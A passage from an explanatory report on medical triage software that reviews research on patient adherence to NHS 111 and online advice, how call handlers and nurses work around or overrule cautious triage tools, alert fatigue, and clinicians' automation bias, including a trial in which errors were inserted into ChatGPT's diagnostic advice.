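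Half of the people who went to A&E after self-care advice arrived within about an hour of the call, which left little time to see a GP or get much worse, so they may never have believed the advice. However, the self-care group also includes callers who hung up before getting any recommendation, and some of them may have decided to go to hospital instead.

The choices of people who stayed away from A&E are harder to judge, because without knowing what happened to them, it is impossible to tell how many were right to ignore overcautious advice and how many were in danger. In London, 34% of those told to go to A&E had no further recorded contact with any service, 15% contacted an out-of-hours GP first and 7% went to an urgent care or walk-in centre. Someone who goes to an urgent care centre with a cut hand has technically not followed the advice, but may have made a good choice.

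The London figure of 35% for GP and community care is almost certainly too low, because Nakubulwa and colleagues had records from out-of-hours GPs but not from ordinary daytime practices. A caller who saw her own doctor the next morning would count as having done nothing. This may also help explain why measured adherence was lower for daytime calls (42%) than for calls at other times (52%). The advice was missing from two-thirds of the records, which makes the overall adherence rate of 49% even less certain.

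*An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* (Pilbery, Smith and colleagues, 2024) fills part of this gap with newer records that include daytime GPs. It followed 56,102 calls from the Bradford area in 2021 in which NHS 111 had recommended primary care. The next contact was with a GP or similar service in 47.6% of cases, and in 38.8% there was no recorded contact with any service within 72 hours. The data covered a period of Covid-19 restrictions and left out visits to pharmacists, so some callers with no recorded contact may have followed the advice.

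Callers' own reports can differ greatly from these records. Nakubulwa and colleagues cite an early postal survey in which more than 80% of NHS 111 patients said they had followed the advice. People may remember following the advice more closely than they did, or may have seen a doctor whose records the researchers didn't have.

There is much less evidence about online tools. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* reports adherence of 67.5% for NHS 111's website and 88% for its telephone service. A call handler may be more persuasive than a web page, but people who choose the website may also be less ill or more independent. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, an earlier review, includes a Dutch study that asked users what they had done after getting advice. Only 35 of 192 users answered, and 20 of them reported following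 the advice.

### Prior belief and the voice experiment

People often have a plan before they ask for advice. In *A multinational survey of patient utilization*, only 27.9% of the online triage tool users surveyed said they would follow a recommendation that differed from their original plan. A high adherence rate may therefore partly reflect how often a tool recommends what the patient already planned to do.

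*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a German experiment on what happens when a voice assistant agrees or disagrees with someone's diagnosis. The researchers gave 81 people eight short cases each. For each case, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then heard a recommendation, which the researchers had written in advance, that supported or contradicted their choice. Half the recommendations came in a human-like voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, mechanical one.

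Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the recommendation contradicted it, and in 1.2% when it agreed. The choice of voice made no measurable difference to how often they did so, although participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy. Because the design was the same for everyone and the two voices read identical text, this is fairly good evidence that a friendlier voice doesn't make people much more likely to follow a recommendation. However, the estimate for changes of diagnosis was imprecise, and participants found both voices fairly artificial.

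The researchers interpret their results as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports existing beliefs. The difference in how often people switched is weak evidence for this, because people have little reason to abandon a diagnosis that has just gained support. Their better evidence is that confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after disagreement.

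Even this could partly be sensible reasoning. Suppose a woman is 60% sure of her diagnosis and gives each of two alternatives a 20% chance. She believes the AI is right 80% of the time and that its mistakes are split equally between the two wrong answers. If it agrees with her, she should become about 92% sure. If it recommends one of the alternatives, she should switch and be about 67% sure of the new diagnosis. Without any bias, her confidence rises a lot in the first case and barely changes in the second. The participants who switched behaved much like this, ending up 0.24 points more confident than before.

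The people who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it are better evidence of bias. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than the 0.96-point rise that followed agreement. But people who distrusted the AI were probably overrepresented in this group, and they had less reason to lower their confidence.

The experiment also can't show over-reliance. The researchers had no medical training and did not assess whether diagnoses were correct, so a participant who switched may have corrected a mistake or made one. Most participants were under 35, many came from the researchers' own networks, and none was worried about a real illness. The results are most relevant to the man with the aching calf. If he already suspects a strained muscle, a chatbot that suggests the same diagnosis may make him more confident without giving him any new evidence.

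### Wording and format

Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared a chatbot with a conventional questionnaire on one public website. Both used the same system to judge urgency, so the main difference was how they asked questions and presented the advice. Users could say what they intended to do afterwards.

Among people advised to look after themselves, 85.4% of chatbot users intended to do so, compared with 61.9% of questionnaire users. Few people in either group intended to follow urgent advice. Among those advised to go to an emergency room, 23.7% of chatbot users and 10.5% of questionnaire users intended to go. Among those advised to call an ambulance, 11.5% of chatbot users and 4.9% of questionnaire users intended to call one.

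A conversation may well reassure people more than a form does, but users chose which version to use, so the chatbot could equally have attracted people who were readier to trust it. Among those who finished, 31.2% of chatbot users answered the question about their plans, compared with 5.9% of questionnaire users. Nearly half of the people who started with the chatbot gave up before getting any advice. The researchers work for Infermedica, which makes both versions, and what users said they planned to do may differ from what they did.

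If conversation with a chatbot does make people more willing to stay at home, that would help someone with a cold but harm someone with a blood clot. The study can't show which happened more often, because no clinician reviewed whether the advice was correct.

Website users may have been so unwilling to call an ambulance partly because they had to make the call themselves. When an NHS 111 call handler decides that a caller needs an ambulance, the handler arranges it unless the caller objects. The 67% adherence in London and the 11.5% on the website therefore measure rather different decisions. Many website users may also have judged the warning excessive. The scoping review reports that people told to call an ambulance or go to A&E often turned to a GP or self-care instead, because they considered the recommendation inappropriate. Others ignored advice because they felt unable to describe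 their symptoms accurately to the tool, or because they had already spoken to a doctor.

Some patients misremember the advice rather than reject it. Nakubulwa and colleagues cite studies in which people recalled a different recommendation from the one on record. A text message after the call, repeating what to do and when to seek further help, would be a cheap remedy.

### Access to the recommended service

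Patients can only follow advice to see a GP if a GP is available. In Bradford, NHS 111 told some callers that they needed primary care within an hour. Among those whose next contact was with a primary care service, only 37% got that contact in time. For a two-hour limit, the figure was 51%. A caller who gives up after two hours and goes to A&E will appear in the data to have ignored the advice, even though the recommended service didn't see them in time.

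The Yorkshire figures fit this explanation. Among callers told to contact primary care within an hour, 15.1% went to A&E, compared with 3.4% of those told to do so within 24 hours. But callers given the one-hour limit were probably more ill, so some would have needed A&E even if a GP had been free. Lewis and colleagues could not separate the two reasons.

A booked appointment is not good evidence that the patient followed the advice, even though booking should make it easier to follow. In Bradford, 59% of callers for whom NHS 111 had booked a GP appointment had no recorded healthcare contact in the next 72 hours, compared with 36% of other callers. Bookings were mostly for daytime calls, and these callers may have been less ill. Some may have recovered or been unable to leave work, and missed appointments were unusually common in the area that year. Practices may also have failed to record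 some contacts. Whatever the reason, a service that counted bookings as adherence would overstate how many people got care.

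## How staff work around or overrule the tool

Staff often have reasons not to act on the tool's urgency rating. A receptionist may know that a patient can't type, and a nurse may hear that a caller is less ill than the answers on the screen suggest. Most of the evidence on how staff respond comes from researchers who watched them at work in call centres and general practices. The staff they watched often departed from the official procedure, sometimes without their managers' knowledge.

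### Which departures are workarounds

An override is open, so anyone who checks later can see that a staff member disagreed with the software, whereas a workaround may leave no trace. An error is an unintended departure, such as clicking "no" after mishearing the caller.

A departure becomes an accepted local adaptation when the organisation responsible for the system agrees to it. Turnbull, Pope and colleagues (2014), in *The work, workforce, technology and organisational implications of the '111' single point*, describe an NHS 111 call centre where the electronic link to the ambulance service occasionally failed. The centre's protocol was for call handlers to telephone after every ambulance request to check that the request had arrived. This would have been a workaround if a handler had done it on her own initiative.

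The same act can fall under several of these headings. A receptionist who fills in the online form for a caller may be doing what the practice intends, as at the practices Chappell and colleagues studied, where staff entered every telephone request this way. If she has six callers waiting and ticks "no" to all the safety questions without asking them, because the caller sounds well, she is using a workaround, and the doctor will see a form on which the patient appears to have denied chest pain. She isn't gaming the tool, because she believes the answers are true. If she asked about chest pain and misheard the reply, the form would look the same, but she would have made an error.

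A call handler who rephrases a question may be using the software correctly, because NHS Pathways lets handlers use their own words as long as they keep the clinical meaning. One handler told Turnbull and colleagues that she would ask whether a child was like a ragdoll, because a parent might agree that a child was "floppy and lifeless" when the child was only sleepy. She was trying to get an accurate answer, whereas a handler who has already decided against an ambulance and rewords the question until the caller says no is working around the software. A handler who enters "no" when the caller clearly says yes, to get the outcome he prefers, is gaming it.

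It is hard for an observer, and perhaps for the handler too, to tell good questioning from steering. Another handler told the researchers that the way you ask can change the response and "convince someone", which could describe either.

Some GPs told HSSIB that they insisted on speaking to every patient. If the form only collects information, they are working around a process meant to settle some requests by message, rather than overriding a recommendation, unless their practice has adopted the rule as policy, which would make it an accepted adaptation. If the tool rates urgency, a GP who ignores every rating is under-relying on it whenever the rating is right.

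This caution takes up staff time. In the invented practice from the section on demand, a form takes 4 minutes to read and an appointment takes 10. If all 40 patients who write in also get an appointment, staff spend 1,160 minutes on 100 contacts, up from 1,000 before the form. The practice would do better without the form, unless the written account shortens the conversation or helps staff see urgent patients sooner.

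### What call handlers did

Turnbull and colleagues spent 356 hours observing five NHS 111 call centres and the urgent care centres linked to them. Call handlers refer patients to these urgent care centres to see GPs, nurses and other clinicians. The researchers also held focus groups with 47 staff and sent a survey to 745, and somewhat more than a third replied.

Several of the same researchers had already studied the software in three earlier services: a 999 ambulance control room, a single telephone number for urgent care, and a GP out-of-hours service. *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (Pope, Halford and colleagues, 2013) is based on 491 hours of observation between 2008 and 2010 and interviews with 64 people. The software has changed since then, but the reasons staff gave for departing from it would apply to almost any cautious tool.

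Many staff thought the software sent too many ambulances. NHS 111 call handlers were not allowed to lower the urgency of a call themselves, so some passed the call to a clinician, who could. Handlers who felt that an ambulance was unnecessary might let the caller choose whether to have one, knowing that many didn't want it. Less often, handlers asked a question again or restarted the assessment to get a less urgent result. They also did this to make sure that a caller who worried them got an ambulance.

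New handlers often sent more ambulances than experienced ones. Turnbull and colleagues say this was partly because new staff had not yet learned to explain the questions and probe the answers. That is plausible, but experienced handlers would also send fewer ambulances if they had learned to steer callers away from them.

Staff also thought the software sometimes offered too little. At two of the five NHS 111 sites, both of which had previously run GP out-of-hours services, handlers were reluctant to tell callers to see their own GP within three days. They often booked these callers into an urgent care centre or passed them to a nurse instead, although the official rule was to pass callers on only if they were unhappy with the advice. When several handlers admitted this in a focus group, their manager asked, "How many more people are doing things like that?"

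The handlers did this because they felt that someone who rang on a Saturday morning did not want to wait until Monday, and because they didn't want to be responsible if three days turned out to be too long. Their solution passed both the work and the responsibility to clinicians, some of whom resented it. One GP was irritated to be asked for telephone advice about a patient the software had directed to a pharmacy.

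Pope and colleagues found the same habit in the out-of-hours service. One handler explained that callers wanted a doctor or nurse, not a pharmacist within three days, so she would leave the assessment early and give them an appointment. This probably pleased the callers, but it defeated much of the purpose of triage.

A handler in the ambulance control room openly overrode the software to send an ambulance to an anxious elderly woman who had trouble speaking and hearing. The woman had already spoken to two services, and under the software's recommendation she would have had to explain everything to a third. The handler called her decision "naughty" and defended it partly by saying she hadn't done an override recently. The decision was kind and may have been right, but it used an ambulance that another caller might have needed. Because it was an override, a supervisor could at least ask her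 about it.

Some handlers left out questions that embarrassed them. Turnbull and colleagues give the example of not asking an elderly man about drug or solvent abuse. The answer would nearly always be no, but asking everyone will catch the rare patient whom nobody would suspect. A handler who asks only the patients she suspects will miss that patient, and the record may not show that she skipped the question.

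Managers at the out-of-hours service allowed call handlers to skip the assessment for patients who were dying. These patients often couldn't answer detailed questions about their pain, a clinician would see them quickly whatever they said, and the doctor would ask everything again. Unlike the questions about drugs, these questions were therefore unlikely to change the outcome, so there was a better reason to skip them.

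### Nurses who choose the starting symptom

Research found similar behaviour among nurses who used telephone triage software before NHS 111, although nurses have their own clinical knowledge to draw on. In *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise* (2005), Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues studied NHS Direct, an earlier advice line staffed by nurses. According to Turnbull and colleagues, the study found that the nurses used the software in a range of ways and combined it with their own expertise to give each caller an individual service.

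Experience can also help nurses avoid the software's checks. *Telenursing*, an article about telephone nurses in Sweden, cites Swedish and UK studies in which nurses learned which main symptom to enter to get questions that matched their own view of the problem. They used the software to confirm a decision, although it was meant to rule out severe illness.

Suppose a man rings with a cough and chest pain. A nurse who thinks he has a chest infection enters "cough", and the software asks about phlegm and fever, then advises that he see a GP. If she had entered "chest pain", it would have asked about signs of a heart attack. She answered every question honestly and the recommendation agrees with her, but this is weak evidence that she is right, because the symptom she entered determined which questions the software asked.

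Staff sometimes have to choose a set of questions without knowing which symptom matters more. Turnbull and colleagues watched a handler who couldn't decide between the questions for breathlessness and those for chest pain, because the patient's chest hurt when she breathed. He put her on hold and asked a supervisor, who told him to use chest pain. The resulting advice was to contact a doctor within six hours. Choosing the more dangerous symptom is a sensible rule in such cases, and asking a colleague lets someone else see the choice.

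### Clinicians who start again

When an NHS 111 call handler passed a call to a nurse, the nurse was supposed to check the assessment and continue from there. Many preferred to start the assessment again. Nurses at one site knew they could lose marks for this when auditors reviewed their calls, but one said it was better to "lose two points, rather than lose a life". They also worried about their professional registration, because they would be accountable if the handler had missed something.

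In the survey, 70% of non-clinical staff agreed that call handlers without clinical training could assess calls safely with NHS Pathways, compared with 27% of clinical staff. This doesn't show which group was right, because handlers had an interest in believing they did the job safely and clinicians had a professional interest in believing it needed a clinician. The clinicians at urgent care centres also saw only the patients NHS 111 had sent them, so they were more likely to notice unnecessary referrals than callers who had safely stayed at home.

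GPs at the urgent care centres made little use of the summary that came with each patient. They complained that it listed the symptoms a patient did not have before the ones they did have. One GP showed the researchers a summary that began with a sore throat and mentioned the patient's rectal bleeding only further down. A doctor who relied on that summary could have prepared for the wrong consultation.

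Repeating the assessment protects patients against mistakes in the first one, but it duplicates work. It can also lose information. If a patient tells the handler that a headache came on suddenly but forgets to tell the doctor, the doctor will know only if she reads the summary. Doctors would be less tempted to ignore a shorter summary with the main problem and any warning signs at the top.

Turnbull and colleagues did not measure how any of these practices affected safety. They found that the numbers of both clinical and non-clinical staff grew at every site, partly because NHS 111 attracted more calls, but also because the software and its users needed supervisors, trainers, auditors and nurses. A service that hires cheaper staff to operate triage software may therefore save less money than it expects.

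### Converting and abandoning online forms

In general practice, some of the extra work comes from putting every request through the tool. *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice* reports on 12 practices in England, Scotland and Wales that researchers followed for 28 months, from 2021 to 2023. In practices that used web forms for all patients, support staff spent time typing into forms what patients had told them by phone or at the desk. This put everyone in one queue, which is fairer than giving priority to patients who submit forms themselves.

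The forms produced a lot of information, much of it irrelevant, and staff did not have time to read it all. Patients who had to send a separate form for each problem ended up seeing several people, although one GP could usually have dealt with everything together. Some practices had skilled staff sort the requests, which left fewer of them to see patients. When less skilled staff did the sorting, patients sometimes saw the wrong person.

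One GP in the study thought the electronic system had improved safety and given the practice more ways to consult, but had reduced its capacity. In the same practices, however, warning symptoms such as acute chest pain occasionally ended up in a queue for the next working day. The researchers attribute this to patients' limited knowledge of health. A doctor who rang every patient would catch some of these cases, but only if she rang soon enough.

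Some of the practices had begun to limit their use of digital triage or give it up. This openly rejects the tool and makes workarounds unnecessary, but it may also remove useful features, such as a written account for patients with hearing loss. Because the study was almost entirely qualitative, it can't show whether practices that kept their forms were safer than those that dropped them.

HSSIB found that not all GPs had specific training in online consultations, and that some were uneasy about making decisions from the limited information on a form. Training might therefore reduce unnecessary calls to patients. It wouldn't help when a form omits an important question, and the GP is right to call the patient in that case.

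### Emergency nurses and AI recommendations

Hospital software usually shows its recommendation to a nurse who is with the patient, so she has more information than the software and can overrule it openly. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) analysed a system that three US emergency departments installed between May 2021 and April 2023. The system estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with a plain-language explanation. Nurses can choose a different level.

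The researchers compared the 180 days before each installation with the 180 days after. After installation, nurses placed 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%, and 39.7% in the middle level, down from 48.8%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the system. Less urgent patients could go to a fast-track area, so moving people out of the middle level could well have shortened the wait.

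These figures suggest that nurses took some notice of the recommendations, but don't show how often nurses accepted them. The departments received 7,840 more visits in the second period, while low-urgency ratings rose by 12,366. If all the additional patients had minor problems, they would account for nearly two-thirds of that rise without any change in how nurses rated patients. The shares also don't show whether the new ratings were more accurate. The researchers, who include employees of the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer, mainly set out to estimate the financial effect.

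*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports a survey of nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments that had all introduced the same AI triage system. The survey ran between June and August 2025, after at least three months of use. Nurses' intention to use the system was related to how risky they thought it was and to psychological safety, which usually means feeling able to speak up without punishment. A survey at one point in time can't show cause and effect, and a nurse who intends to use the system may still reject many of its recommendations.

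*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites studies from Canada and Australia in which AI recommendations agreed with expert nurses' assessments in 76% to 92% of cases. These figures measure how similar the two sets of ratings are, so they don't show whether nurses follow or overrule a recommendation that differs from their own assessment.

Suppose a nurse would have agreed with the software about 850 of 1,000 patients before seeing its advice. For the other 150, she keeps her own rating 50 times and switches to the software's 100 times. The hospital's records will show 50 overrides and a 95% acceptance rate, but not that she switched in two-thirds of the cases where she initially disagreed. To find this out, the hospital would have to ask nurses to record their own rating before seeing the software's, at least for a sample of patients.

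There is still little research of this kind. In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, Hong, Crowder and colleagues review studies on nurse-led triage in emergency departments and describe these systems' fit with nurses' real work as poorly defined. A hospital about to buy such a system therefore has little basis for predicting how often its nurses will overrule it, or for judging how often they should.

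### What a high override rate means

The right number of overrides depends on how often the tool is wrong. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study by Verzantvoort and colleagues in which a tool over-triaged 10 of 126 assessments and under-triaged 14. Staff who always triaged correctly would have overruled that tool in 24 cases, or 19%. In another study in the review, by Liu and colleagues, the tool over-triaged 29% and under-triaged 17%. If both figures apply to the same assessments, those staff would have overruled it nearly half the time.

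Clinical alerts are warnings that appear while a doctor or nurse is doing something else. Prescribing software, for example, may warn a doctor about a possible interaction between two drugs even when she has prescribed them together for years and is monitoring the patient. After enough irrelevant warnings, she may start to dismiss them without reading them. This is called alert fatigue, and a triage tool that flags too many requests can also cause it.

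A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are bad or that staff have stopped reading them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a practice's tool produces 1,000 urgent alerts, of which only 100 are correct:

| How staff respond | Alerts overridden | Correct alerts overridden | False alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every alert and judge it correctly | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismiss nine in ten without reading | 900 | 90 | 90 |

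Staff override 90% of alerts in both cases, but in the first they have spared patients and the hospital 900 false alarms, while in the second they have missed 90 urgent patients. Ordering staff to override less often would make the careful group's decisions worse and might only lead the careless group to accept more alerts at random.

To tell justified overrides from careless ones, someone has to review a sample of the overridden alerts and find out what happened to the patients. How long staff take to respond can also help. A nurse who dismisses a warning in half a second has probably not read it, though she may have recognised a false alarm she had checked twice that morning. Attentive staff should also accept a larger share of the alerts that turn out to be serious.

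Asking staff why they ended an assessment early is less informative than one might expect. At one NHS 111 site, a clinical adviser complained that call handlers were ending far too many assessments early and usually gave "complex medical history" as the reason. Some of those patients no doubt had complex histories, but once staff know that nobody will question a reason, they can give it for every call they would rather not finish.

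Bad alerts and inattention also tend to occur together. If nine alerts in ten are false, a busy doctor who ignores them will usually be right, and each harmless dismissal gives her another reason to ignore the next. Telling her to concentrate harder is unlikely to work for long. Removing the least useful alerts would help more, provided designers check which urgent patients those alerts had identified.

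### Repairs and hidden departures

Workarounds may keep a poor system safe. Call handlers can hear that a caller is breathless or confused, and they know some questions mislead people. One told Turnbull and colleagues that everyone says yes to the question about a "ripping or tearing" pain, so handlers learn to ask it differently. Staff also found apparent inconsistencies. A clinical adviser described giving the software the same answers for a baby and a toddler, and getting a more urgent outcome for the toddler. If handlers had followed every such recommendation, fewer ambulances would have been available, and callers might have been no safer.

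Something similar may be true of general practice. HSSIB found few reports of serious harm from online tools, and one explanation it heard was that GPs err on the side of caution. If so, the low number reflects the GPs' extra telephone calls as well as the quality of the forms. A practice that stopped making those calls because the forms seemed safe could see more harm.

But a workaround can also bypass a safeguard, and the person using it may never find out. The software is cautious partly because it has to be safe when used by people without clinical training. An experienced handler admitted that he went through the questions quickly because he knew them well, and that he might sometimes miss something. Another, who had told a man to ring his own GP, wished there were a way to check what happened to the man.

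Without that information, experience can make staff overconfident. In the first section's example, one caller in 100 at the threshold for an ambulance had a real emergency. A handler who talked one such caller a week out of an ambulance would go about two years, on average, before getting one wrong. By then he would have had nearly a hundred apparent successes, and he might not hear about the failure.

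Hidden departures from the script also make the software harder to improve. If handlers reword the question about ripping pain, the recorded answers will look reasonable and the designers will have no reason to change the question. New handlers will keep reading out the original wording and sending unnecessary ambulances. An override leaves evidence that the handler disagreed, so repeated overrides on one question can help designers find the fault.

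One workaround is for handlers to go back and ask a question again. Researchers could use recordings of NHS 111 calls to judge whether handlers who do this are clarifying the question or steering the caller towards a different answer. Clinicians could listen without knowing the final outcome and write down the answer they thought the caller had given. If they usually agreed with the second answer, the handler was probably clarifying. If the caller had clearly said yes the first time and then gave way under pressure, the handler was probably steering.

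Researchers would also need to know what happened to the patients. They could link the calls to later ambulance journeys, hospital admissions and deaths, but a simple comparison with other calls would be misleading, because handlers steer callers away from an ambulance when they already sound well. It would be better for a clinician to ring back a random half of these callers and count how many needed an ambulance. With emergencies in only one call in 100, even 1,000 callbacks would find about ten, so a small local audit that found none would prove little.

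The circumstances in which handlers restart an assessment can also suggest why they do it. Turnbull and colleagues found pressure at every site to keep ambulance numbers within acceptable limits, and Pope and colleagues report that handlers in the 999 service had targets for how their calls ended. Handlers who restart assessments mainly for symptoms that callers tend to misunderstand are probably compensating for a bad question, but if they do it mainly at the end of a month in which they have sent too many ambulances, they are more likely to be responding to the target than to the patients.

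A call centre can approve or forbid each workaround separately. It could adopt the ragdoll question for every handler and still require them to ask elderly men about drugs. But staff would first have to describe what they really do, and they are unlikely to do so if they expect to lose marks for it.

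## When clinicians follow wrong advice

Staff show automation bias when they accept a recommendation that their own observations should have led them to question. A call handler who restarts an assessment to avoid sending an ambulance makes the opposite mistake, trusting their own judgement over the software.

Suppose an emergency nurse assesses a man of 70 with an ache between his shoulder blades. The software rates him 4 on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which would suit a strained muscle. The nurse sees that he is pale and sweating but confirms the 4, and he sits in the waiting room with a tear in his aorta. Researchers call her mistake an error of commission, because she acted on wrong advice.

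An error of omission happens when staff miss something because the system didn't flag it. Suppose a GP opens an inbox of 80 online requests, six of which the tool has marked in red. She reads those six closely and skims the rest. In one of the unmarked requests, a man with long-standing back pain mentions in his last sentence that he has gone numb between the legs. This can mean something is pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine, and he may need urgent surgery. The tool gave her no false information about him, but without the red marks she would have read his message more carefully.

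What the tool displays partly determines which kind of error staff make. If it had printed "routine" beside the man's message and the GP had accepted that, she would have made an error of commission, although the man would have waited just as long.

Clinicians can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose a nurse correctly judges whether a patient is urgent 80% of the time, the tool is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 patients in every 100, and the tool will be right about 18 of them. If the nurse knows nothing else about these patients, she should follow the tool each time, even though she will then be wrong about the other eight. Those eight cases are over-reliance, but she weighed the advice sensibly. She would be biased if she ignored information the tool doesn't have, such as a patient's pale skin, or stopped looking for it.

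### From cockpits to clinics

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in research on aviation. They were interested in people who use automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning makes an error of commission, and a pilot who overlooks a fuel leak because no warning light came on makes an error of omission.

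In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed the problem to limited attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about. A receptionist with a queue at the desk and a ringing telephone is in that position for much of the morning.

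In a 2012 review of research on clinical decision support, Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring errors of commission by counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rates in the reviewed studies ranged from 6% to 11%. It also cites a meta-analysis, covering tasks such as reading heart tracings and giving drugs, in which wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely. If clinicians would otherwise get 20 decisions in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with that increase.

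In a randomised trial of modern AI advice, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians diagnose written cases with AI recommendations. Systematically biased recommendations made the clinicians less accurate. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove this effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that language models' fluent, confident explanations make automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

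### What each comparison can show

Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting errors in the advice and seeing how much worse clinicians do. The size of the effect depends on what researchers compare the wrong advice with.

Suppose clinicians diagnose 70% of cases correctly without help, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Accuracy differs by 30 percentage points between correct and wrong advice, but only 10 of those points are harm from the wrong advice. The other 20 are the benefit of correct advice, which the wrong-advice group did not receive. In general, if *u* is accuracy without help, *c* with correct advice and *w* with wrong advice, then *c* − *w* = (*c* − *u*) + (*u* − *w*), and only *u* − *w* measures the harm from wrong advice.

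| Comparison | What the difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice against no advice | How much harm the wrong advice did | Whether a person's wrong advice would have done as much |
| Wrong advice against correct advice | Harm from wrong advice plus the lost benefit of correct advice | How much of the gap is harm |
| The same clinician's answers before and after wrong advice | How many correct answers changed | How many would have changed anyway on a second look |
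| Identical wrong advice labelled as AI or human | Whether the machine label adds to the effect | Whether either kind of advice is worse than none |

A hospital choosing a tool also needs to know how often the advice is right. In the example, a tool that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy from 70% to 87%, even though it misleads clinicians when it is wrong. It would raise accuracy as long as it was right more than a third of the time. A large automation bias can therefore coexist with a large overall benefit, but average accuracy does not measure how serious the new mistakes are.

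All of these comparisons use wrong advice, so they measure errors of commission. To measure errors of omission, researchers would have to show clinicians a dangerous case that the tool had not flagged, and compare how often they noticed it with and without the tool.

### The trial in Pakistan

Qazi and colleagues (2026) report the best-known experiment with a chatbot, a randomised trial, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

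The physicians could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers left these recommendations unchanged for the 22 physicians in the control group. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

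Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), sets out the planned scoring. For each case, participants listed three possible diagnoses, with the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Each part earned points, and the total was converted to a percentage.

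| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The first-choice diagnosis is easier to interpret than the reasoning score, because one wrong suggestion can lower the reasoning score several times, through the diagnoses a physician lists, the findings she cites and the tests she orders. Physicians who saw flawed advice named the wrong illness as their first choice in about one case in four, compared with one in ten in the control group.

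Both differences are averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If scores on the other three didn't change, the 14-point average corresponds to a loss of about 28 points on each flawed case. If the 30% who never consulted ChatGPT were also unaffected, those who did lost about 40 points on each flawed case. These figures are rough, because a physician who spotted an error might also have stopped trusting the correct recommendations, which would have lowered scores on the other cases too.

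With only 44 participants, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the confidence intervals are far from zero. The team had planned to recruit 50 participants to detect effects as small as 8 points, so the shortfall matters little.

The trial compared flawed advice with unaltered advice and had no group that worked without AI, so it is unclear whether the physicians who saw flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. They may have done better, since half of their recommendations were still sound. All the physicians had 20 hours of training, which didn't prevent the effect, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether training reduced it. A separate trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians.

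An error rate of one case in two is also much higher than a doctor would expect of a leading chatbot. In the earlier example, the nurse was right to follow a tool that was correct 90% of the time. If the tool were correct only half the time, it would be right in only 20% of their disagreements, and she should keep her own judgement. The physicians didn't know that the researchers had made ChatGPT's advice worse, so some of their deference may have been a reasonable response to its usual performance.

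### Misinformation or a bias towards machines

The trial's result may show the ordinary effect of misinformation rather than a bias towards machines. Doctors who receive false information reason less well, whether it comes from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT, and only its accuracy differed, so the comparison can't show that the physicians gave the advice extra weight because a machine had produced it.

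This criticism of the design is fair if automation bias means trusting a machine more than a person who gave the same advice. The term can also mean giving a machine's advice too much weight. A physician who believes a chatbot over clear evidence in the case has done that, even if she would have believed a colleague just as readily. But the trial doesn't establish this broader kind of bias either, because it didn't measure how much weight the advice deserved.

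To test whether the AI label itself matters, researchers could tell some physicians that the correct and flawed recommendations came from ChatGPT, and tell a control group that the same texts came from a senior colleague. If flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points in both groups, the label would have made no difference. If it lowered them by 14 points under the AI label and 5 under the colleague's, the 9-point difference would be due to the label. The researchers would also have to tell participants how reliable each source usually was, because it is reasonable to trust a specialist more than a medical student, or a good chatbot more than a bad one.

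*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier, similar experiment with chest X-rays. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight cases with written advice, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

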